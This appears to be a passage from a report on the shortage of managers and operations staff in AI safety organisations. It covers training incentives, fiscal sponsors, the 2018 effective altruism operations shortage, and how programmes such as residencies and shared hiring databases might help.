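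Suppose a junior manager produces $100,000 a year and earns $90,000, and training would raise her output to $140,000. If other employers push her pay up to $130,000, her employer still makes only $10,000 a year from her. If her pay rises only to $110,000, her employer makes $30,000 a year, or $20,000 more than before. In that case, an employer that expected her to stay for two years could spend up to $40,000 on training her.

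Pay can lag behind skill because changing jobs is hard, or because other employers can't tell how good someone is. Acemoglu and Pischke, in *Why Do Firms Train*, show that the second reason can lead the same industry to either of two stable outcomes. Either people change jobs often and employers have little power over them and provide little training, or people stay and employers train more.

In AI safety, outsiders find it hard to judge how good a manager is, and nonprofits often keep salaries for similar jobs close together, so a manager's pay may rise more slowly than her skill. This gives employers a reason to train her. But the field is small, and a rival can find out how good she is with one phone call, which weakens that reason. Employers told MATS Research that they wanted standard evaluations of fellows written by mentors they trusted. Such evaluations would help good candidates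 get hired, but if employers used them for their own staff, rivals could more easily recruit the people those employers had trained.

Nonprofits probably have the least reason to train staff in skills that AI companies also want, such as recruiting quickly for a growing organisation, because those companies can pay an experienced recruiter far more than a nonprofit can. Knowing which small research groups do good work is less valuable to AI companies, so a nonprofit can teach it with less risk of losing the person.

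### When rival employers share a mission

Becker's employer loses its whole investment when a trained worker leaves. An AI safety nonprofit may not, because a manager who joins another AI safety organisation is still working on the problem that the nonprofit exists to solve. How much this changes the decision depends on how often people leave, where they go, and how much the employer values other organisations' results. Training is worthwhile if:

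p × V + (1 − p) × q × θ × V > C

V is the value of the training to whoever employs the manager next, minus the increase in her salary. C is the cost of the training, p is the chance that she stays, and q is the chance that she joins another AI safety organisation if she leaves. θ is how much her current employer values that organisation's results relative to its own, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally).

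Suppose V is $100,000, C is $60,000, p is 0.5 and q is 0.6. An employer that cares only about its own results expects a return of $50,000 and won't train her, while one that cares equally about other organisations expects $80,000 and will. Training her is worthwhile if θ is above one-third.

Many employers in the field would probably say their θ was close to 1. In practice it may be much lower, because donors judge a nonprofit mainly by its own work, and its chief executive has to fill the vacancy when a manager leaves. Organisations also disagree about which work reduces the risk. A nonprofit campaigning to stop the development of more powerful AI might think it worse for a manager to join an AI company's safety team than to leave the field.

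A chief executive who is too busy to bring in an outsider is also too busy to train a deputy, however much she wants the field to have more managers. Employers in the field complain far more about having too few people to supervise juniors than about losing juniors to rivals, so lack of time probably explains more of the shortage of training than fear of losing staff does.

Donors are in a better position to pay. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving provides well over half of philanthropic spending on AI safety. Coefficient Giving loses very little when a manager moves between two organisations it funds, so it could reasonably pay for a deputy whom a single nonprofit would consider a luxury. The nonprofit would still have to find someone to train the deputy.

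### Outsourcing the back office

A small project can avoid hiring its own finance and personnel staff by joining a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money and contracts for it. In the usual arrangement, according to Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal Sponsorships for AI Safety Research*, the sponsor receives the project's grants, pays its salaries and expenses, files its returns, and checks that it spends the money on a charitable purpose. The project's founders don't have to set up their own charity.

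Ashgro, a sponsor specialising in AI safety, recommends itself to projects that are temporary or too small to run their own charity, such as a researcher with a grant or a new policy organisation with five staff. When Ashgro advertised for an operations associate, it listed knowledge of AI safety as "nice to have" and said that lacking it shouldn't stop anybody from applying. The work included invoicing the UK government, checking expenses, and working out how to withhold tax from prizes.

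If projects share operations staff, the field needs fewer of them. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* says the research organisation had four full-time staff supporting sponsored projects for much of 2024. It sponsored or incubated seven projects that year, which would have needed seven operations staff if each had hired one. But sponsors can't take every project, and by the end of 2025 Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects, according to its *Special Projects*. Some of the others were probably unsuitable, and the figures don't show how many it lacked the staff to help.

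Sponsorship is most attractive to small organisations because the fee rises with spending. Rethink Priorities' fees typically start at 14%. A project that paid 14% of everything it spent would pay $70,000 on a budget of $500,000, much less than an experienced employee would cost. On a budget of about $1.8 million, it would pay $250,000, enough for a full-time employee with overheads. Larger projects also have more reason to resent working within another organisation's rules. Apollo Research and Epoch, which studies trends in AI, both used Rethink Priorities as a sponsor and later left.

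Other providers work for organisations that are already independent. Impact Ops, an agency founded by three people in April 2023, had 11 staff and more than 50 clients two years later. It offers finance, recruitment, background checks, operations audits, computer systems, and help setting up a legal entity. Its clients work on many causes, and it has named METR as an early client. Its income comes mainly from client fees, which is some evidence that nonprofits find the work worth paying for.

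University research groups may have a payroll office and still be unable to hire an assistant quickly. The EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes a charity of that name that gives free services to university groups working on risks to humanity's survival. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supported the charity partly because universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on administrative help.

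Outsourcing suits hard operations because the client can say in advance what it wants, such as a correct tax return filed on time, and check whether it got it. A chief of staff's work is much harder to put into a contract, because a large part of it is noticing problems that nobody asked them to look for. An outside agency could collect figures on staff turnover, but somebody inside the organisation has to realise that two good researchers are about to resign because they can't stand their manager.

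Recruitment can be partly outsourced. Rethink Priorities' team recruited 42 of the 114 people who joined its sponsored projects. The Simon Institute, a governance think tank, asked Impact Ops to help fill three posts, and Impact Ops reports that the institute gained a good new team member without using much of its own operations staff's time. An agency can write the advert, run the tests and arrange the interviews. The employer still has to decide what kind of person it needs, and many AI safety hiring rounds go wrong at that step.

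Organisations that outsource well still hire senior operations staff. Chris Akin, who was Apollo's chief operating officer, said in a testimonial published by Rethink Priorities that Rethink's help let Apollo launch far sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute, another Impact Ops client, commissioned an audit of its operations because a new operations director was about to start. In both cases, the provider made a senior manager's job easier, but the organisation still had to find the manager.

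### What AI does to the need for managers

Impact Ops reports "notable success" with AI in accountancy, using tools such as Briefcase, and uses AI to offer cheaper background checks on donors. It gives no figures for hours saved or mistakes made, and it has an interest in looking efficient. The claim is still believable, because accounting involves much repetitive work and a second person can check the results against bank records.

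Impact Ops expected recruitment to benefit next. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, people who run fellowships are usually very sceptical about letting AI review CVs, though some use it to reject obvious mismatches. Even that could help, because if AI correctly rejected 400 of 670 applications, a recruiter who now spends 30 seconds on each could spend about 75 seconds on each of the rest without working longer.

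AI may reduce the need for junior staff more than for senior staff. Employers told MATS Research in late 2025 that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code that somebody later had to rewrite. The same may be true in operations. An experienced finance director can see that an AI-written budget has left out employer taxes, while a recent graduate may not know to check for them.

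AI could make it harder to fill senior roles by promotion. New associates at Ashgro start with very basic tasks, such as filling in email templates and uploading invoices, and move on to harder ones as they learn. AI can do many of those basic tasks, so an employer might stop hiring associates and have nobody to promote three years later. Or it could hire them and give them harder work from the first month, which would train them faster but take more of a manager's time.

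Kairos and Constellation call it plausible that AI could automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work, but they don't argue for this at length. If they are right, managers could become scarcer even if AI also does some of the managers' work. The table shows an invented organisation with 14 staff, whose projects each take 100 hours of research and 40 hours of management and operations today.

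| Effect of AI | Research hours per project | Management hours per project | Managers needed with 14 staff | Managers needed for today's number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Speeds up research most | 20 | 30 | 8.4 | 3 |
| Speeds up both equally | 20 | 8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Speeds up management most | 80 | 10 | 1.6 | 1 |

In this example, the organisation needs more managers only if AI speeds up research more than it speeds up management, and the organisation uses the time saved to run more projects. AI safety organisations are likely to use the time that way. Kairos and Constellation say that the field has plenty of ideas for projects and too few people to carry them out, and donors expect to have much more money to spend.

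It is less clear whether AI will speed up research more than management. The employers MATS Research interviewed expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years, and strategic judgement, dealing with people, and directing AI systems to become more important. This supports Kairos and Constellation's view. However, much operations work, such as arranging visas, pensions and performance reviews, grows with the number of people an organisation employs. A small team using many AI systems to run experiments could therefore produce more research with less administration.

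Directing AI systems that do research may also differ from managing human researchers. Somebody has to choose the questions and notice when a result is wrong, and a former researcher is probably better at this than a former hospital manager. AI could therefore increase the demand for people to direct research without much increasing the demand for experienced managers from other fields. It would also make promoting researchers a better choice than it is now.

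### Missing records

One person in the 2026 interviews worked at a six-year-old organisation with no written record of how it had made its decisions. To find out why it did things a certain way, they had to contact a series of former staff, and they or their successor would have to do so again after another departure. Other interviewees described a similar lack of written procedures. An employee used to tracking revenue found no established way to measure whether a nonprofit was achieving its aims.

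Poor records increase the number of people the field needs. If operations managers stay for two years and each new one loses the equivalent of six months' work reconstructing what their predecessor knew, they lose a quarter of their time in the job. If good records cut the loss to two months, it would fall to a twelfth. Across 300 managers, the time saved would be equivalent to having 50 extra people.

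All three alternatives to an outside hire also depend on written records. A newly promoted director can learn from the notes her predecessor left behind. An agency can take over payroll quickly if somebody has written down who gets paid what and why. An AI tool can apply a written travel policy to a hundred expense claims, but if the only manager who knows the policy hasn't written it down, she has to check the claims herself.

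Fiscal sponsors help with this for a while because they have working procedures that remain in place when a project's staff leave. A project that outgrows its sponsor has to build its own procedures. When the charity Giving What We Can separated from its sponsor, it paid Impact Ops to help set up new legal entities and the systems to run them.

The shortage of managers and the lack of records may reinforce each other. A good operations director writes procedures in her first year, but an organisation without a director tends to put this off. Its staff then spend more time on problems that somebody has already solved, which frustrates them and gives them another reason to leave. An employer can break this cycle fairly easily by having departing staff spend their last two weeks writing down how they did the job, if somebody has time to read it.

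## The shortage announced in effective altruism in 2018

Effective altruism, the movement from which much of AI safety grew, has already had a shortage of operations staff. 80,000 Hours announced it in March 2018 and by 2020 thought it had eased. By early 2022, several people involved in hiring believed it had returned.

Effective altruists work on several causes, chiefly global poverty, animal welfare and risks to humanity's survival, including AI. The 2018 shortage is partly an episode in AI safety's own early history, because many of the movement's employers were also the main employers in AI safety. That year's survey of the movement's leaders included people from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. Twelve people with operations experience advised 80,000 Hours on its article, and eight of them had worked at MIRI or at the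 Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied long-term risks.

### The article and its evidence

Todd and Duda argued in *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* that operations was among the most valuable work anyone in the movement could do. 80,000 Hours has since edited the article and retitled it *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, but it still relies mainly on a survey from August 2017.

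80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) gives the results of that survey, which 38 people answered, mostly at a leaders' meeting in California. They chose the skills their own organisation needed and those the whole movement needed. Good judgement got 41 mentions, and management and general research got 33 each. Operations tied for fifth place with 23, 10 for respondents' own organisations and 13 for the movement. It appeared higher in the article because 80,000 Hours ranked skills by what respondents' own organisations needed and left out broad areas such as policy and answers that weren't types of job, such as good judgement.

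Survey respondents also estimated how much money would make up for a recent hire being unavailable to any employer for three years. The median answer was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. Those figures covered every kind of job, so 80,000 Hours asked two managers who hired operations staff about those roles in particular. Kyle Scott, of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a good senior one at $5 million. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, of the Future of Humanity Institute, valued an excellent hire towards the top of the survey's range. He said a typical project manager there raised about $1 million a year in grants. These are two people's guesses. The survey was rough too, and 80,000 Hours noted that many respondents had answered one of the harder questions backwards.

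The article was more persuasive about why operations staff might be scarce. The movement attracted researchers, philosophers and software engineers, and colleagues tended to notice operations work only when something went wrong. New money was also allowing organisations to grow from five people to more than 30, a size at which they needed more formal systems. University research institutes often couldn't offer higher salaries because the university set them.

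80,000 Hours doubted that outsiders could fill most of these jobs, except in areas such as accounting and law. In its experience, staff who cared less about effective altruism were much more likely to leave. They also struggled to persuade colleagues who expected rough numerical estimates and confidence intervals in everyday decisions. Several organisations had trouble finding even a good bookkeeper.

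Malo Bourgon of MIRI thought the movement already had suitable people, but that they overlooked the work because they assumed anybody could do it, and so took well-paid jobs elsewhere and donated part of their salary. If he was right, an article could help just by changing their minds.

### How the shortage eased

80,000 Hours followed the article with two podcast episodes, which its *Operations at high impact organisations* dates to June and July 2018. One guest was Tanya Singh of the Future of Humanity Institute. The other was Tara Mac Aulay, who had risen from head of operations to chief executive at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences. *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission* covers her interview, including what she thought the article got wrong. Amy Willey Labenz, who ran events for the Centre, was also working on an event to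 bring in more operations staff.

Leaders' demand for operations staff seemed to jump just after the article came out. According to 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), operations moved into first place in June 2018 with 41 mentions from 37 leaders, and management came second with 37 mentions. The number of leaders who wanted operations skills for their own organisation doubled from 10 to 20. The organisations may have needed more operations staff as they grew. But many of these leaders had probably read the article, and three worked for 80,000 Hours, so the article's publicity may have caused some of the increase.

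In July 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism put the same question to a similar group, and 33 people replied. After adjusting for the number of people and answers, the Centre found that mentions of operations had fallen by 16, putting it in sixth place. That leaves about 25 mentions, close to the 2017 figure. No other skill fell by more than six mentions or rose by more than eight, so the drop in operations was probably more than noise. Respondents named operations more often for their own organisation than for the movement. They may have thought that other employers had solved a problem their own organisation still had.

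80,000 Hours then added a note to its article, which it had lightly edited in 2020. The note said that the article "and other efforts" had made people more interested in operations. Several hiring rounds had succeeded, fewer jobs were open, and the openings were more competitive. Employers also seemed to find it easier to hire people from outside the movement, which the original article had said usually didn't work out. 80,000 Hours still recommended the career and expected the need to continue as the movement grew.

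Others described a similar change. One person heard from operations staff at a 2019 conference that the need had fallen, and thought many people had applied for jobs after the article appeared. Another found that nearly everyone who kept looking for operations work for six months got some.

An easier job market didn't necessarily mean open hiring was working. None of the five staff at the second person's organisation had formally applied. Two had been volunteers, one had been a contractor, and two already knew people there.

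### Why it came back

In early 2022 someone who worked in policy asked whether the shortage had become worse than ever, after hearing complaints from senior people at three or more organisations. Someone who worked on hiring at Open Philanthropy agreed that the need was urgent, and could easily think of at least ten organisations or projects struggling to find skilled operations staff who cared about the mission. Over the previous year, people had asked them for recommendations for operations jobs more often than for any other kind. They thought the need had grown mainly in that year, as older organisations expanded and new projects started.

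A former operations worker at CHAI rated the need for each type of job from 0 to 10. Junior project managers scored 5, experienced project managers and COOs 7, and people who could manage others 8. Chiefs of staff and personal assistants who could act for a leader scored 9. The worker thought COOs were slightly less scarce because existing operations staff could grow into the job quickly. An 80,000 Hours staff member thought the shortage had eased by early 2020 but had probably got worse since then.

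A publicity campaign can fill existing vacancies without preventing a later shortage. As an invented example, suppose the movement has 30 empty operations posts, and each year it adds 20 posts and attracts 20 suitable people. An article then brings in 30 extra people once, which fills the empty posts. If new funding later raises the number of new posts to 40 a year and still only 20 suitable people arrive each year, 30 posts will be empty again after 18 months.

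### The employers that never had a shortage

One recruiter in the 2022 discussion had never seen a shortage, and said several other operations staff had also been surprised by the 2018 article. In about 2018, a hiring round had drawn about 50 applications worth reading, including two or three from highly skilled people. By 2022, a typical round drew more than 100, including about ten from highly skilled people. The recruiter worked for a different organisation by then, so some of the increase may be due to the new employer's reputation.

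The recruiter thought the main difference was that both employers let everyone work remotely. They could hire effective altruists from anywhere, while an employer in San Francisco or Oxford had to compete with similar organisations for people willing to live there. A remote employer could also offer a salary that was good by local standards without paying San Francisco wages. Most of the organisations that people in the discussion described as struggling seemed to be hiring only in the Bay Area.

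This could explain why employers gave such different answers, particularly since the leader surveys mostly covered people in the movement's main cities. In *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis*, a reader calculated that about half of the 2019 respondents worked in London and 30% in the Bay Area. Rethink Priorities, a remote employer that reported no trouble hiring for operations, said the organisers hadn't invited it.

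But remote work doesn't explain the changes over time. Leaders in London and the Bay Area reported less need for operations staff in 2019 than in 2018, although most still worked in the same cities. The recruiter's count of strong candidates also rose while both employers were remote.

The type of work may matter as well as the location. Another participant suggested that animal charities found hiring easier because they could recruit from a much larger animal advocacy movement. The recruiter agreed that an employer working on many causes had an advantage. After reading the other answers, the recruiter accepted that the unmet need was probably greater than they had first suggested. They thought the real shortage might be of founders and executives.

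### Leader surveys since the funding collapse

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and many projects lost money they had expected. This should have reduced the shortage of operations staff, because employers with less money create fewer jobs.

The 2023 leader survey had no question about which skills were scarce. Its 41 respondents were asked mainly about causes, the movement's direction and the lessons of FTX. On average, they leaned towards agreeing that the movement had a leadership vacuum (4.85 out of 7), although some pointed out that the question was ambiguous. Seven respondents mentioned improving governance and organisational structures after FTX, which would require good managers even at organisations that had stopped growing.

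In a separate 2023 survey, Michel Justen, Ollie Base and Angelina Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism asked 54 AI safety experts which groups the field should try harder to reach, and 19 replied. Information security experts came first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students. Respondents also wanted more outreach to senior professionals. The question was mainly about technical and policy groups, so the answers are weak evidence about the need for operations staff.

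Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 attendees of the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, asking them to rate how valuable each skill would be over the next five years. Leadership and strategy came first, with an average of 6.8 out of 7, and several kinds of management also scored highly. Respondents agreed more about operations than about most skills. The attendees weren't a typical group of employers, because the organisers had chosen them partly for their work on branding and funding.

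| Survey | People | Operations | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 38 | 23 mentions, tied fifth | 33 mentions, tied second |
| June 2018 | 37 | 41 mentions, first | 37 mentions, second |
| July 2019 | 33 | About 25 mentions (adjusted), sixth | Demand still high |
| 2024 | 25 | More agreement than on most skills | Rated highly |

The 2024 results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because a skill can be very valuable without being scarce. Still, these rankings can change a lot. Skill in general research tied for second place in 2017 but was among the lowest-rated by 2024. One person who hired researchers said they knew of dozens or even hundreds they would be keen to employ, but that it was much harder to find anyone who could develop and carry out a strategy alone.

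The leaders in 2024 also said that filling a senior post was worth $1.45 million more, on average, than leaving it empty, and that hiring their second choice was worth about $995,000 more. If those figures are roughly right, an employer with a decent runner-up should almost never leave a senior post empty, so long vacancies would suggest that employers had no acceptable second candidate. But Rethink Priorities warned that respondents found these questions hard, so the figures may be badly wrong.

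### Who or what filled the posts

The shortage could have corrected itself between 2018 and 2020, as the shortage of web developers apparently had. According to 80,000 Hours, organisations had a significant need for web developers and engineers in 2016, but a year later nobody named web development as a need for the whole movement. It thought skills scored this low mainly because plenty of people already had them, and partly because some organisations had recently hired for such jobs.

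Growth in the number of people joining the movement can't easily explain why operations improved more than other areas. Leaders were about as worried about finding talent in 2019 as in 2018, so the general shortage hadn't eased. The change in employers' attitudes to outsiders is better evidence of self-correction. Employers that had once preferred effective altruists found that other people could do some of the work without special training. Outsiders may also have become more interested in the movement, which would have had the same effect.

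Alternatively, the article and podcasts may have solved the problem by telling people about it. The timing fits, because applications reportedly increased after the article came out, and leaders' demand for operations fell far more than for any other skill. Bourgon's account of capable people overlooking the work may also explain why information might have been enough. But 80,000 Hours was judging the success of its own article. Demand may also have fallen in 2019 because the 2018 figure was unusually high, perhaps partly due to the same publicity.

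The evidence from 2019 onwards best fits a third account, in which junior posts filled up but the shortage of senior staff never ended. Demand for operations staff fell in 2019, but leaders still wanted managers, and the constraint they most often wrote in was a lack of time to manage and train new staff. In 2022 the former CHAI worker saw much less need for junior project managers than for chiefs of staff, and the recruiter who had never had trouble hiring accepted that executives might be scarce. Leadership and management were still among the most wanted skills in 2024, and AI safety employers have since said that chiefs of staff are among the hardest people to hire. Meanwhile, some experienced managers from outside were turning down senior operations jobs because they would have had too little say in strategy.

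If this account is right, growth and turnover may explain why the junior staff who joined after 2018 had not filled the senior posts by 2022. Promotion could be fast. According to 80,000 Hours, Carrick Flynn joined the Future of Humanity Institute as an office manager on a three-week contract and was assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI about two years later. Some of the new staff probably rose like this. But the organisations were growing, and people reported high turnover in operations, with dull junior jobs and stressful senior ones. Someone who left after 18 months would have filled a junior vacancy without becoming available for a senior one.

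The campaign probably helped to fill junior posts, but it is impossible to say how much without a comparison group. Management is the closest thing to one, because leaders wanted managers throughout and 80,000 Hours publicised operations much more heavily than management in 2018. Demand for operations fell the following year while demand for management stayed high, which suggests that the campaign helped. However, becoming a good manager takes longer than learning junior operations work, so demand for the two might have diverged even without the campaign.

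Employers could have tested this by recording how many strong candidates applied for operations jobs and for a similar job, such as communications, before and after March 2018. If strong candidates per round had risen from three to ten in operations and from three to eight in communications, the campaign could account for about two of the seven extra operations candidates, and the rest would probably have applied anyway. Asking applicants why they applied would also have helped, although people often don't know.

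Another article would probably achieve less in AI safety today. The 2018 campaign could draw on people in the movement who had never considered operations. AI safety organisations already advertise their need for generalists, and they still reject many experienced applicants. The earlier shortage also took about two years to ease, and if AI safety keeps growing by 50% a year, it will more than double in that time.

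## What deliberate programmes do and whether they work

AI safety trains far more researchers than managers. Kairos and Constellation count about 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026, and roughly seven programmes for all other roles, with about 300 participants. Those 300 are training for many different jobs, so there are few for each. Until the spring of 2026, the main routes into fieldbuilding were Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, for people who organise university groups, and a few places on Constellation's Astra Fellowship. Kairos and Constellation estimate that these led to five to ten hires a year.

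This imbalance doesn't prove that the field trains too few managers. By the same estimates, AI safety employs a few thousand researchers and a few hundred other people, or perhaps ten researchers for each generalist. It trains seven or eight for each generalist, so generalists' share of training places roughly matches their share of jobs. The imbalance is a problem only if the field now needs more managers per researcher than it has. Kairos and Constellation think it does, because there aren't enough people to carry out good ideas for research and policy.

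They also think that generalists lack a clear route into the field. A would-be researcher can take a BlueDot course, learn engineering at the ARENA bootcamp, work with a mentor through the SPAR programme, win a place at MATS and then apply for a junior job. Someone who wants to manage programmes typically runs a student group and hopes to be hired. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them*, a guide that came out of a new residency, says the field loses most potential generalists between learning about AI safety and having anything to show a selection committee. That claim is an impression, but it fits what experienced applicants report.

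### Residencies for generalists

Kairos and Constellation set up the Generator Residency to give generalists this missing experience. It ran in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026 and paid each resident $6,000 a month, plus housing and travel. Residents spent the first weeks meeting people in the field and writing proposals. They then had a budget to carry out projects, with advice from staff at organisations such as METR. The residency replaced Astra's fieldbuilding track, which had only two fellows in the first half of the year.

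Some of the 27 residents did the jobs that employers find hardest to fill, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. One was chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and spent most of the time recruiting. Another was chief of staff to the head of Constellation's events team, and a third worked on recruitment and strategy at METR. Others tried to improve the supply of managers. One interviewed more than ten managers in the field, found that new ones usually get no training, and started a workshop series for them.

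Two of the residents' projects, M3 and the Longitude DC Intensive, have since become programmes. cleverhack's directory, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), lists M3 as a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and the Longitude DC Intensive as an introduction to policy work for technical people.

The residency aims to place most job-seeking residents in full-time jobs within 12 months of its end. That deadline is August 2027, so it is too early to judge the residency by this goal. In September 2026, Kairos called the first cohort successful without giving placement figures. Whether the residency meets its goal also depends on who counts as job-seeking. If 15 of the 27 residents looked for jobs and nine found them, the residency would have placed 60% of job-seekers but only a third of all residents.

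Other programmes for generalists are just as new. MATS scheduled its first Founding and Field-Building track for 28 September to 4 December 2026, with a stipend of $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* says that promising ideas now outnumber the "general managers" available to lead them. SPAR has added a category for generalist projects, and GovAI, a research organisation, will run a London fellowship in summer 2027 that is open to operations and programme management professionals.

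Research fellowships have existed for longer and have better records. MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and 10% founded an organisation in the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that MATS is unusually prestigious and that other fellowships may do worse. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the people they choose probably had good prospects anyway. The fellowships' success is a reason to try something similar for managers, but we can't infer from it how many managers a residency would add.

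### Advice and matching for experienced people

Successif, High Impact Professionals, Consultants for Impact and Probably Good offer career advice and run events for people who already have careers. 80,000 Hours does similar work through its advice calls, which depend on donor funding. These services help capable managers who can't find a suitable post or explain their experience to an employer, but can't do much for them if employers want years of experience in the field.

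An adviser can help without training anyone, for example by explaining the field's job titles to a hospital manager and introducing her to an employer. But the employer still has to know what it wants. In the 2026 interviews, someone who worked in talent matching said they were asked to screen candidates for "taste" and "judgment" without an agreed definition of either.

Matching services are short of staff too, and several told the interviewers that they were struggling to handle the number of experienced people approaching them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that the field has nothing for professionals on the scale of university groups, which reach many students and give their organisers practical experience before they apply for jobs. A similar programme for professionals would have to reach many of them, give them relevant experience and credibility, and then connect them with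 employers, and an advice call does only part of this.

A three-day workshop is much easier for a working manager to fit in than three months in Berkeley, particularly if she has children. Two Generator residents organised one in September 2026, the free Lateral Workshop for mid-career and senior professionals, with talks, individual conversations and support afterwards. Kairos, which runs similar events for people earlier in their careers, considers short workshops the best way it knows to get people who have heard of AI safety to move into it full time, and it plans to add some for mid-career people.

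Participants' eventual jobs will be hard to credit to any one programme. Someone who has taken a BlueDot course, spoken to 80,000 Hours and attended Lateral Workshop before becoming a chief of staff could appear in three organisations' success figures, so adding up those figures would count one hire three times.

### Incubators

Constellation's incubator offers new organisations office space, operational support and access to its network. Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, Halcyon Futures and BlueDot also run incubators, and Kairos plans to open one for non-technical projects in early 2027 with its funding from Coefficient Giving.

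An incubator can let someone with management ability enter the field without first persuading an employer to hire them. However, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that incubators and donors usually want founders with credibility in the field, which people mostly gain through research. An experienced manager may therefore face much the same barrier as in a hiring round.

Incubators can also worsen the shortage of management staff. If an incubator helps ten people found ten nonprofits, and each nonprofit needs an operations lead and a programme manager within a year, the incubator has found jobs for ten people and created 20 vacancies. This may still be worthwhile if the nonprofits do important work. Shared finance and personnel services would reduce the number of extra staff they need.

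The available evidence doesn't show whether founders are scarce. Zurek guesses that a few tens of AI safety organisations start each year, and knows of no incubator that has published evidence of having too few promising applicants.

A recent example suggests that some founders are easy to find. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes the launch of a two-week programme for founders in San Francisco. The first two days of publicity brought five sign-ups, three of them spam. Within five days the programme had 30 participants and was turning good people away. The organiser calls the participants excellent, but wrote this before the programme began.

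### Shared hiring tools

Organisations in AI safety collect information about thousands of candidates but share it inefficiently. *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* describes how the director of a fieldbuilding organisation used another organisation's list of applicants who had agreed to share their details. The director had to find the right person to ask, request the list, search it by hand and export the promising names to another program. The candidates then had to answer many of the same questions again.

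Kairos is building a database called Talent Commons to replace this. Training programmes and employers would add information about people who consent, and recruiters could search it. Kairos is testing it with several fieldbuilding organisations, including MATS and Constellation. High Impact Professionals also has a directory that employers can ask to use.

A shared database could save a lot of wasted work. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for a job, they spend 2,000 hours between them, and only the successful applicant's four hours lead to a job, according to the 2026 interview study. Employers could also use the database to find good runners-up from earlier hiring rounds before advertising again.

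But sharing judgements spreads mistakes. Suppose each employer has a 30% chance of wrongly dismissing a good candidate. If five employers judge her independently, the chance that all five dismiss her is about 0.2%. If all five rely on a single rating with the same error rate, it is 30%. Kairos says candidates will be able to see everything in their profiles, add to it and opt out. That gives them a chance to correct errors, which they don't have with private references. A database that stored work samples would be safer than one that stored only ratings, because employers could reach their own conclusions.

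AI safety employers could also agree on a competency framework for research managers, which is a written list of what someone in the job should be able to do, with examples of good and poor work. Outsiders would then know what to demonstrate, and inexperienced interviewers would know what to ask. One person in the 2026 interviews recommended a more ambitious model, the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Candidates passed one national assessment that every federal agency recognised, then had two paid years to see whether they and the government suited each other.

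A common assessment would be harder to introduce in AI safety because there is no single employer to adopt it. Employers that disagree about how much a manager must know about AI would also disagree about the pass mark. They could more easily agree on how to assess budgeting, hiring and supervision, and could test knowledge of the field separately.

### How many people a programme adds

A placement count exaggerates what a programme has achieved if some participants would have found comparable work without it, or took jobs that equally good applicants would have got. A simple correction is:

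people added = people placed × (1 − share who would have entered anyway) × (1 − share of the rest who displaced someone equally good)

Suppose a residency has 25 residents and places 15 of them. A third of the 15 would have entered the field anyway, which leaves ten. A fifth of those ten took a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled, which leaves eight. The residency can truthfully report a 60% placement rate, but it added eight people to the field. The table shows how much the final number depends on the two corrections.

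| Invented case, with 15 people placed | Would have entered anyway | Displaced someone equally good | People added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main illustration | 1/3 | 1/5 | 8 |
| Posts would otherwise stay empty | 1/3 | 0 | 10 |
| Many good applicants for each post | 1/3 | 4/5 | 2 |
| Residents already had excellent prospects | 4/5 | 1/5 | 2.4 |

The displacement figure depends on whether there is a shortage. A resident who gets a job displaces nobody if the employer had no other acceptable candidate, but if there were plenty, the residency mostly changes who gets hired. A programme could place 15 people in either case, so its placements can't prove that the field needed it. The formula also slightly understates the programme's benefit, since a displaced applicant may find another job in the field.

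A resident who would otherwise have become a researcher is a harder case, because the field gains a manager but loses a researcher. Kairos and Constellation would probably welcome the exchange, because they think additional researchers outside the top 10% now add less than they used to. A programme should still report such residents separately from those who would have stayed in banking.

80,000 Hours roughly estimates how many AI safety careers would not have happened without BlueDot's courses. More than 7,000 people have taken the courses, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 around 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot was responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an unmeasured assumption, chosen to be modest. At 2%, the estimate would be about 20 careers.

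The figure of nearly 1,000 would mean that most of the field had taken a BlueDot course, since 80,000 Hours elsewhere puts the whole field at over 1,000 people in 2025. Perhaps the field is much larger than that estimate, or BlueDot defines an AI safety job more broadly. Some people may also have taken the course after they were hired, in which case it can't have caused them to enter the field.

Kairos used a stricter method. It had an AI system search for former participants who now work full time in AI safety, and staff then checked each one. This process found about 80 people at organisations that Kairos considers central to the field. Kairos had trained over 600 people by its first anniversary, so the 80 are at most about 13% of its participants. Many participants were students, however, who may enter the field later.

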